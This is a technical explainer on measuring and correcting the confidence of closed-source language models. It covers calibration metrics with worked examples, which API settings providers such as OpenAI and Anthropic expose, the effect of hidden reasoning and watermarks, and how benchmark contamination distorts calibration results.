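# Calibrating closed-source language models without output probabilities

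## Calibration and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 given as the probability that an answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. People can use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check. In another of the paper's examples, a diagnostic network hands a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low, which works only if the network makes more errors when it is less confident.

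The obvious source of confidence for a language model is the set of probabilities from which it generates text. Anyone can read these probabilities in an open model, because its weights are free to download. The provider of a closed model withholds the weights and training data, and outsiders use the model through an interface that often returns only the text.

Much of the early evidence on closed models concerns OpenAI's Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub. The calibration studies used a later version, code-davinci-002. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* lists it as a base model in the GPT-3.5 series, meaning it was trained to predict text but not then trained to follow instructions.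 OpenAI opened GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, to developers on 1 March 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). GPT-4 came out the same month. OpenAI first trained it to predict text and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its hardware and how its training data was constructed. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues ran all three models between October 2023 and February 2024 for *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024). Nobody can fully repeat that work through the public interface, because OpenAI retired Codex on 4 January 2024.

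### From token probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit of token k, then

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Interfaces that reveal token probabilities usually report their logarithms, hence the common name "logprobs".

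Most interfaces let the user adjust how tokens are drawn through a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For two candidate tokens, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature always makes a single choice of this kind more uncertain, but they dispute the common claim that it must make whole passages more diverse. Some users also exclude the least likely tokens. Chen and colleagues, for example, used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability, in their case 95%.

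Because the draw is random, the same question can produce very different answers, so a single reply shows little about how the model would answer if asked repeatedly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems.

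### Why a likely wording is not the same as a likely answer

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product is a poor estimate of the probability that the reply is true, partly because it shrinks as the reply gets longer. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of 0.36, and a longer sentence that makes the same point with the same probability per token has a lower one.

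Chen and colleagues tried to pick the best of many Codex programs without running the tests. Choosing the program with the highest total log-probability, which penalizes longer programs, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing by the average log-probability per token, which removes that penalty, did better. For Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions, it raised the share of solved problems from 37.7% for a single attempt to 44.5%. Choosing by the test results reached 77.5%, so token probabilities carried some information about correctness, but only enough to close about a sixth of the gap.

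Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked GPT-3 which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. The model's knowledge of population is the same in both cases, but hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all synonyms of an answer minus the probability of the one wording listed. If the leading option is far enough ahead, the loss cannot change which option ranks first, but it still makes the confidence in that option too low.

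One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to add up the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do this for questions such as the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should count as one answer. Nobody can list every possible wording, so they sample many replies and have a second model reduce each to a short answer. They take the share of replies that give the most common answer as the model's confidence.

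Even that share measures only how often the model would give an answer. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a language model learns what people are likely to write, and people write some false things often and some true things rarely. In an example from the GPT-4 report, the model was asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the correct answer is Perkins. If a thousand samples all gave Presley, the confidence would be 1 and the answer would still be wrong.

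We therefore have to measure whether the frequencies of the model's answers match how often those answers are correct across many questions, but there is reason to expect that they sometimes will. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, penalises badly placed probability. Suppose a model gave 70% to its favourite answers on some class of questions and only 60% of those answers were right. Shifting a little probability away from them would improve its predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed. Consistent with this account, base models in their experiments were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models with instruction training were not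 reliably calibrated either.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. OpenAI reports that the pretrained model was highly calibrated and that post-training, the later stage that includes RLHF, significantly hurt its calibration. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of the open model Qwen3 with and without post-training and finds the post-trained ones better calibrated at every size and under all three confidence-estimation methods tested. Knowing how a provider trained its model is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is calibrated.

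### Three measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence p:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can check this for every value of p, so researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did so with questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, that option was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave similar probabilities to answers that were right only 55% of the time.

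The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such comparisons into one number. Sort N answers into groups by confidence, usually intervals of equal width. If group m holds nₘ answers with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Zero is the best value. The result depends on where the boundaries between groups fall, which is one reason why Lyu and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure instead. This is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. With cᵢ as the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

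Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and no grouping is necessary.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

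A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

An example with ten answers shows how the three can disagree. Suppose a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and five others a confidence of 0.6, and three answers in each group are right.

The answers at 0.9 confidence have an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.3, and the answers at 0.6 confidence have no gap. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

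For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the five answers at 0.9 add 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65. At 0.6, a right answer contributes 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, so those five add 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. Dividing the total of 2.85 by the ten answers gives 0.285.

For the AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong answer in 6, and the other 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. The scores therefore do not distinguish strong answers from weak ones, although they appear to. Someone with time to check five answers would pick the five at 0.6 and find two of the four errors, the same number they would find on average by picking five at random.

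Replacing every confidence score with 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. Both measures improve, but the confidence is now the same for every answer, so it cannot help anyone choose which to check. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that predicting the average frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative.

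Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it assigns a confidence of 0.99 to the six right answers and 0.95 to the four wrong ones, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but the confidences are far too high for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
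| 0.6 for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the six right, 0.95 for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1 |

(The ECE in the last row puts all ten answers in one group, from 0.9 to 1.)

The Brier score ranks the last row worst, although its scores are the most useful, since a function that mapped 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 would make them perfect. No function of the scores in the first row can bring the Brier score on these answers below 0.24, because both groups are right equally often. Plaud and colleagues describe a decomposition that splits the Brier score into a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the first row, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 and the remainder is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 removes the calibration error but leaves the remainder at 0.24.

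The remainder of the Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.24 when the model is right 60% of the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time. A stronger model can therefore have a better Brier score even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Studies of confidence need to report both calibration and separation, for instance with ECE and AUROC, even if they also report a Brier score.

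### Temperature scaling

When the probabilities are visible, the standard correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It uses the same formula as the temperature setting for sampling, but T is fitted to make the reported probabilities match how often the answers are correct, and the text is left unchanged. The user collects questions with known answers that were not used in training, records the model's logits for the possible answers, and finds the single T that, when all logits are divided by it, gives the correct answers the highest total log-probability. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The options on each question stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. On one image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% this way, while matrix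 scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of parameters, overfitted and raised it to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro show that using log-probabilities instead of logits gives an identical result. Temperature scaling is still a benchmark for language models: *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses it with labelled test data as the bound for judging its own label-free method. In the first row of the table, if each question is treated as a choice between two options, the best T is about 4.7. This changes 0.9 to 0.61 and 0.6 to 0.52, and lowers the ECE from 0.15 to about 0.05. The AUROC stays at 0.5, because with two options the correction never changes the order of the scores. A user of a closed model can collect labelled answers, but the provider decides whether the interface returns probabilities to rescale.

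## What a closed model's interface reveals

Providers decide whether to return output probabilities separately for each model, and sometimes for each way of running it. In late 2026, OpenAI's strongest models return no probabilities, but some of its cheaper ones can if the user turns reasoning off. Users therefore need to check what a model's interface offers at the time of the test before choosing a calibration method.

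### Five features and the methods that need them

Five features matter for calibration: token probabilities, temperature control, several samples per request, token biases and visible reasoning. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's chat interface, defines the first four.

A user who sets logprobs to true gets the log-probability of each token in the visible message. A second setting, top_logprobs, also returns as many as 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities. A user can then take the model's confidence in option B of a multiple-choice question from the probability of the token "B" and correct it by temperature scaling. Twenty tokens are usually enough. If option D is missing from the list, its probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities, so if they sum to 0.998, D has at most 0.002.

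Sample consistency measures a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers to one question agree, which depends on the temperature. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Two replies will agree 68% of the time at that temperature, 89% at 0.5 and 56% at 2. A user who cannot set the temperature can still count agreement, but cannot tune the method or reproduce a study that used a different setting.

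The setting n requests up to 128 replies to one prompt. A user can also get many replies by sending the same prompt repeatedly, often at little extra cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the TrustList product directory, lists the OpenAI model, released on 17 November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending a 2,000-token prompt 20 times, with 500 tokens of reasoning and answer each time, costs 40 cents for output. The input adds 32 cents at full price, but only about 4 cents if OpenAI keeps the prompt in its cache between requests.

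Users can make a token more or less likely by assigning it a bias between −100 and 100, which the software adds to the token's logit before sampling. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token, and a bias of 100 effectively forces it. Users can apply biases to confine a model's output to the letters A to D, or to estimate a hidden probability by finding the bias at which the output switches from one token to another.

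Visible reasoning is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Using a second model to grade the individual steps requires access to this text. A summary is a weaker substitute because it may omit doubts and abandoned attempts that would have signaled an unreliable answer.

If an interface offers none of the five, the user can still estimate the model's confidence from text alone, either by repeating the question at the provider's own settings or by asking the model to state its confidence.

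### How access changed from Codex to GPT-6

Of the three models in the early calibration studies, Codex returned token probabilities when Lyu and colleagues ran them between October 2023 and February 2024, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did not. Access also depended on the user. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, released in March 2023 by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, reports GPT-4's probabilities on exam questions, although ordinary users got only text from the model at the time.

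OpenAI added logprobs to its chat interface in December 2023, while Lyu and colleagues were running their experiments. Any claim that GPT-4's probabilities are unavailable therefore needs to include the date it applies to.

Access narrowed again with reasoning models. OpenAI's first, o1-preview (September 2024), returned no log-probabilities, and neither did GPT-5 (August 2025). The restriction then loosened slightly: GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 5 March 2026, reportedly accepted logprobs and custom temperatures only with reasoning turned off. Developers found this confusing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one quotes the error to expect from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

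GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, removed that option for OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI announced that it takes no custom temperature, returns no log-probabilities and cannot run with reasoning off. It also takes no custom top_p, the setting for nucleus sampling. Under OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests to any model in the GPT-6 family must omit temperature, top_p and the logprobs settings whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons too. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run without reasoning, and the restriction does not apply to them in that mode.

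Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not offer token probabilities, so its changes concern sampling. With Claude Opus 4.7, in the first half of 2026, it stopped accepting custom values of temperature, top_p and top_k (which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). It did the same with later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), it removed the three settings from the main methods of its Python library on 20 August. On 7 October it warned developers that requests containing them could fail on the new Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work.

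A researcher who wants to vary the temperature of a Claude model therefore has to use an older one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns of side effects from custom sampling settings on Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The warning doesn't list Opus 4.7 or any later model, which is consistent with the date of the change.

### Watermarks and repeated answers

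Anthropic now puts a watermark into Claude's text. The watermark works through the random choice of words, so it could affect sample consistency.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Often several next words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. An ordinary random number would normally decide between them, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Someone who holds the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. Where only one continuation is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the watermark can't affect the choice. Short factual answers therefore contain few word choices it can influence, while long explanations contain many more.

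Anthropic announced the watermark on 14 August 2026 and has since extended it to older models. According to a release note of 3 November, the watermark covers Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 4.6 might not carry it if a request changes temperature, top_p or top_k.

In its own tests, Anthropic found no effect of the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It reports no measurement of whether the watermark changes how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. Researchers who calibrated a Claude model by sample consistency before Anthropic added the watermark would do well to repeat their measurements before relying on the old figures.

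### The rules in late 2026

The table covers the two companies' most capable generally available models and one cheaper OpenAI model that can run without reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Two of Astra's entries are inferred from TrustList's report that the interface rejects requests to turn off the model's reasoning, and from the GPT-6 rules, under which a model that is reasoning returns no probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. The entries for Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, draw on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and the company's release notes.

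| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra, reasoning off | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No (inferred) | Yes | No |
| Custom temperature and top_p | No (inferred) | Yes | No |
| Several replies per request | Test first | Test first | No |
| Token biases | Test first | Test first | No |
| Reasoning text | Hidden | None to show | Omitted by default; summaries or progress notes on request |

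"Test first" marks settings described on OpenAI's general reference page but not in its GPT-6 guide. Earlier reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-5.2, reportedly rejected token biases and requests for more than one reply, so GPT-6.2 Astra may well do the same.

Fable 5.2 also returns an error if a user writes the beginning of the reply for the model to continue, which some older models allowed. This restriction matters for calibration because a beginning that ends with "The answer is (" makes the next token the letter of an option.

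### How to check a particular model

For any other model, such as Google's Gemini 4, a user has to establish the same facts separately. The release notes and migration guide for the exact model are more reliable than the provider's general reference page. For example, OpenAI's reference page lists GPT-6 Astra as an available model and describes logprobs, which GPT-6 Astra does not support. The page does include a warning that support differs between models.

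The next step is to send a request that uses the setting. An error that names the setting as unsupported shows that it is unavailable for that model, interface and level of reasoning. A successful request is weaker evidence that the setting works, because the software may have ignored it. For example, OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that a request with a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 succeeds but the temperature has no effect. A poster in the OpenAI forum thread suspects something similar of GPT-5.1 and later models. Earlier models returned an error for any top_p other than 0.98, and the poster wonders whether OpenAI has made the setting work or now ignores it, which anyone can test.

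A user can test the temperature setting by asking for a random whole number between 1 and 100, thirty times at the lowest temperature and thirty times at the default. Nearly all the replies at the lowest temperature should be the same. If the two sets are equally varied, the setting has no effect. To test a token bias, the user can ban the first token of the model's usual answer and check whether the answer still appears.

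Reported probabilities are also worth checking against repeated samples, most easily on a question with a one-token answer. If the interface reports a probability of 0.7 for "A" with reasoning off, then "A" should come up about 70 times in 100 replies at a temperature of 1 with no other limits on sampling. In roughly 95% of such tests, the count should be between 61 and 79. A count of 90 would mean that the reported probability does not describe how the interface samples its answers, though even a matching count would not show whether those answers are accurate.

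Results like these can go out of date without any change in the model's name. OpenAI has deprecated its seed feature, a number meant to make repeated requests return the same reply, and never guaranteed identical results. OpenAI advises users of the feature to watch a response field called system_fingerprint for changes in the software behind the interface. A calibration study should record that value where it exists, along with the date, the exact model identifier, the interface and the level of reasoning. For example, GPT-5.4 may return probabilities only with reasoning turned off.

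### Why providers withhold probabilities

OpenAI announces the restriction in its GPT-6 guide and changelog but gives no reason in either. Anthropic warns in its release notes that sampling settings can cause errors but doesn't explain why it removed those settings. The explanations that follow are therefore guesses.

The most common guess is that providers withhold probabilities to make their models harder to copy. A competitor who trains a model on another company's replies learns only the chosen token at each position. With 20 log-probabilities per position, the competitor also learns which other tokens the model could have produced and how likely each was. Anthropic does worry about people extracting its models' reasoning, since "reasoning_extraction" is one of the categories under which Fable 5.2 can decline a request, but this is only indirect evidence about probabilities. OpenAI's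 rules fit the guess imperfectly, because a recent model such as GPT-6.1 Terra can still return probabilities with reasoning off. Perhaps OpenAI considers that mode less worth protecting.

There is little evidence that Anthropic fixed the temperature to protect its watermark, although a low temperature does reduce the random choices that the watermark relies on. Anthropic dropped the settings with Opus 4.7, months before it announced the watermark, and has since added the watermark to models that still accept custom temperatures. It may already have been preparing for the European rules that require such marks, but nothing in its explanation of the watermark suggests this.

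Token probabilities from a reasoning model would mislead the people who used them, and this may be a third reason providers withhold them.

### Probabilities after hidden reasoning

A model that answers directly computes the probability of "B" from the question alone, while a reasoning model also uses the reasoning it has just written. If that reasoning concludes that B is correct, "B" is almost certain to come next, even if the conclusion is doubtful. OpenAI's logprobs setting covers only the tokens of the visible message, so even if it worked for reasoning models, it would report the high probability of "B" but not the probabilities of the reasoning tokens before it.

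To find how likely the model is to answer B overall, one would have to average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(B | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Here r is one complete reasoning text, and the sum is over all possible reasoning texts. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time, and the model then outputs the letter it reached with probability 0.99 and the other letter with probability 0.01. The overall probability of B is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6. A user who saw only the final token's probability would see 0.99 in nearly every reply, whether the answer was B or C.

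A low final probability would still be informative, since it would suggest that the reasoning had not settled the question, but a high one is not very informative. The log-probabilities of the reasoning would not fix this, because they would give the likelihood of only one particular text, while the probability of an answer is a sum over an enormous number of possible reasoning texts.

Turning reasoning off makes the token probability meaningful again, but only for the answers the model gives without reasoning. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without reasoning and 85% of the time with it. Confidence scores that are perfectly calibrated for the direct answers will average 0.6, which is far too low for the reasoned ones. The scores may also rank the reasoned answers poorly, because reasoning can correct some wrong answers and not others. Anyone who plans to use the model with reasoning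 on therefore has to measure its confidence in that mode.

The practical way to estimate the sum is to run the model many times, reasoning included, and count how often it gives each answer. This doesn't require probabilities, temperature control or access to the reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues' results for base models suggest that these frequencies are less likely to match accuracy than the frequencies of answers given without reasoning.

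## What cannot be done without the weights and training data

Even an interface that returned every token probability would leave out much of what researchers use to calibrate open models. Several methods change the model or read its internal states, which requires the weights. To find out why a model is miscalibrated, researchers also need its training data and the checkpoints saved during training. To repeat a measurement, they need the model to stay the same.

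### Methods that need the weights

Lyu and colleagues list ensembles among the established methods that can be impossible to use with closed models. To build an ensemble, developers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and average their predictions. The copies tend to agree on questions that the training data settle and disagree on others. Suppose three of five copies give answer A a probability of 0.95 and answer B 0.05, and the other two do the reverse. The average for A is 0.59. Someone with only one copy might see 0.95, and repeating the question would not reveal the disagreement, because that copy would answer A about 95 times in 100. Ensembles of large models are very expensive, so few people would train one even with full access.

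Dropout sampling is a substitute that needs less compute, but only someone who runs the model can use it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. If researchers leave it on after training and run the same question many times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions estimates the uncertainty.

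Researchers with the weights can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and predicts whether its answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with stated confidence and with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. The table shows Brier scores on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

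| | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| TriviaQA, P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA, probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K, stated confidence | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| GSM8K, P(True) | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| GSM8K, probe | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

On trivia, the probe's score (lower is better) is less than half that of stated confidence for the two smaller models. The gain is small for gpt-oss-20b, whose stated confidence beats the probe on mathematics. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled answers, while the models stated their confidence without any examples. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels, which users of closed models can also collect.

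With the weights, researchers can also alter the parts of a model that produce its stated confidence, which only the provider could try on a closed model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence in several instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components, and adjusting only the top ten greatly improved calibration.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is a partial exception because some providers sell it. The customer supplies the examples and can use the resulting model but does not receive its weights. Researchers have fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence. If the provider does not offer fine-tuning for a model, the customer can only correct the confidence scores after the model has produced them.

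### What the training data would show

A model's confidence is least trustworthy on questions unlike anything in its training data. Density-based methods, which Lyu and colleagues also list, try to detect such questions by comparing the model's internal states on a new question with those on the training examples, and flagging the question if they are far apart. Many open models don't fully allow this either, because their developers release the weights but not the training data.

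Public training data also let researchers study where stated confidence comes from. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, mainly used the OLMo models, whose data are public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score and the model's reply. They then estimated how strongly each example had influenced the stated confidence by checking whether training on the example and training on the confidence statement would push the model in similar directions.

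In OLMo2-7B, examples about the subject of the question had more influence than text resembling talk about confidence in about 59% of the comparisons. In OLMo2-13B, they did in only 44%, so the text resembling talk about confidence usually had more influence. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because the search finds only examples with shared words and, as they acknowledge, individual influence estimates can be noisy.

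Outsiders can at least estimate when a closed model's training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about unpredictable events with known dates and looks for the point where the answers get worse. The method tolerates some guessing and grading mistakes. These gave one model full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, but the cutoff was still clear. However, a cutoff date doesn't show which documents the model was trained on.

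### How memorised questions distort calibration

Most benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make confidence scores look better than they are.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which the model has memorised 300. It answers the memorised questions with a confidence of 0.98 and gets 294 right. It answers the 700 new questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 420 (60%) right. On the new questions the ECE is 0.20 and the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same score. On the whole benchmark the ECE is 0.14 and the AUROC is about 0.70. The scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the whole benchmark only because they separate memorised questions from new ones. This is little help to users, whose own questions will usually be new.

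Contamination also makes corrections fitted on the benchmark inaccurate. If the same model had given all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.85, the fitted function would lower this to 0.71, the overall accuracy, which is still too high for new questions, where the right value is 0.60.

High confidence does not prove that a model has memorised an answer. *LogProber* (2024) points out that models generally appear very confident when answering memorised questions, but they can also be confident because they have worked the answer out, for instance by recognising the pattern in a sequence of numbers.

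Estimates of contamination vary widely with the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines 513 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration. A text-matching scan found 13.8% of them contaminated. A second method, which tests whether models can fill in missing parts of a question, flagged an average of 72.5% across six models. When 100 questions referred to their subject indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder. But if a model's confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would grow by as much as its accuracy fell.

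Measuring the effect on calibration itself is harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) attempted it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* with 11 open and closed models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. In their LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age. It then guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probabilities come from public US life tables, which the models may have memorised.

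Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the written reasoning in all 8,261 responses for evidence that the model being tested had used specific values from the tables. The evidence was strong in 22% of responses, weak in 27% and absent in 51%. The share with strong evidence ranged from zero for GPT-4o to about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then recalculated the ECE using only the responses without such evidence. It rose from 0.029 to 0.050 for o3, barely changed for GPT-4o, and fell from 0.185 to 0.093 for Llama-3.1-70B. Models were still overconfident on the hard questions.

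This makes it unlikely that memorised tables caused the overconfidence, but it doesn't show how much they affected the ECE. Only 36 of o3's responses were left. The remaining questions were also easier for Llama-3.1-70B, which averaged 66.3% on them and 53.5% on the full set. Since the models were most overconfident on hard questions, an easier set would lower the ECE even if memorisation made no difference. A model can also use a memorised value without mentioning it.

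Researchers can run a controlled experiment only if they can train the model. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and compared the version after three passes through the data with the version after ten. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but calibration was worse after ten passes. The later version had memorised its training problems but not the test questions, so this harm differs from the one in the example above. Memorisation made the model's confidence less reliable on new questions, and benchmark accuracy did not reveal this. Ruan and colleagues could detect the problem because they had both versions and could read their probabilities. The later version gave the reference solutions much lower probabilities than the earlier one.

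### Questions the model cannot have memorised

Users of a closed model can best avoid testing it on answers it saw in training by asking about events after its training cutoff. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces KalshiBench, which draws on 1,531 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It keeps only those that closed after the latest cutoff among the tested models (1 October 2025 in the first evaluation) and samples 300 of them. This method requires knowing the cutoff, so it is useful to check the provider's date against an independent estimate such as LLMLagBench's.

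Forecasts are an unusual kind of question, however, so results on them may not carry over to questions about established facts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, split by each model's cutoff. In multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would succeed, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time for advances after its cutoff, 3.8 points less than for earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 69.9% of the time for advances after its cutoff, a drop of 6.3 points.

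In Wu and colleagues' study, the form of the question made a large difference to calibration. On multiple-choice forecasts, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.033 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.022. All six models were overconfident when asked whether an advance would happen at all, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. These results suggest testing a model on the kind of question it will answer in use, even when memorisation is not a concern.

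Another option is to keep the questions private. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to test the stated confidence of 15 models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. Every run on a closed model sends the questions to its provider, so they don't stay entirely private.

### Whether RLHF harms calibration

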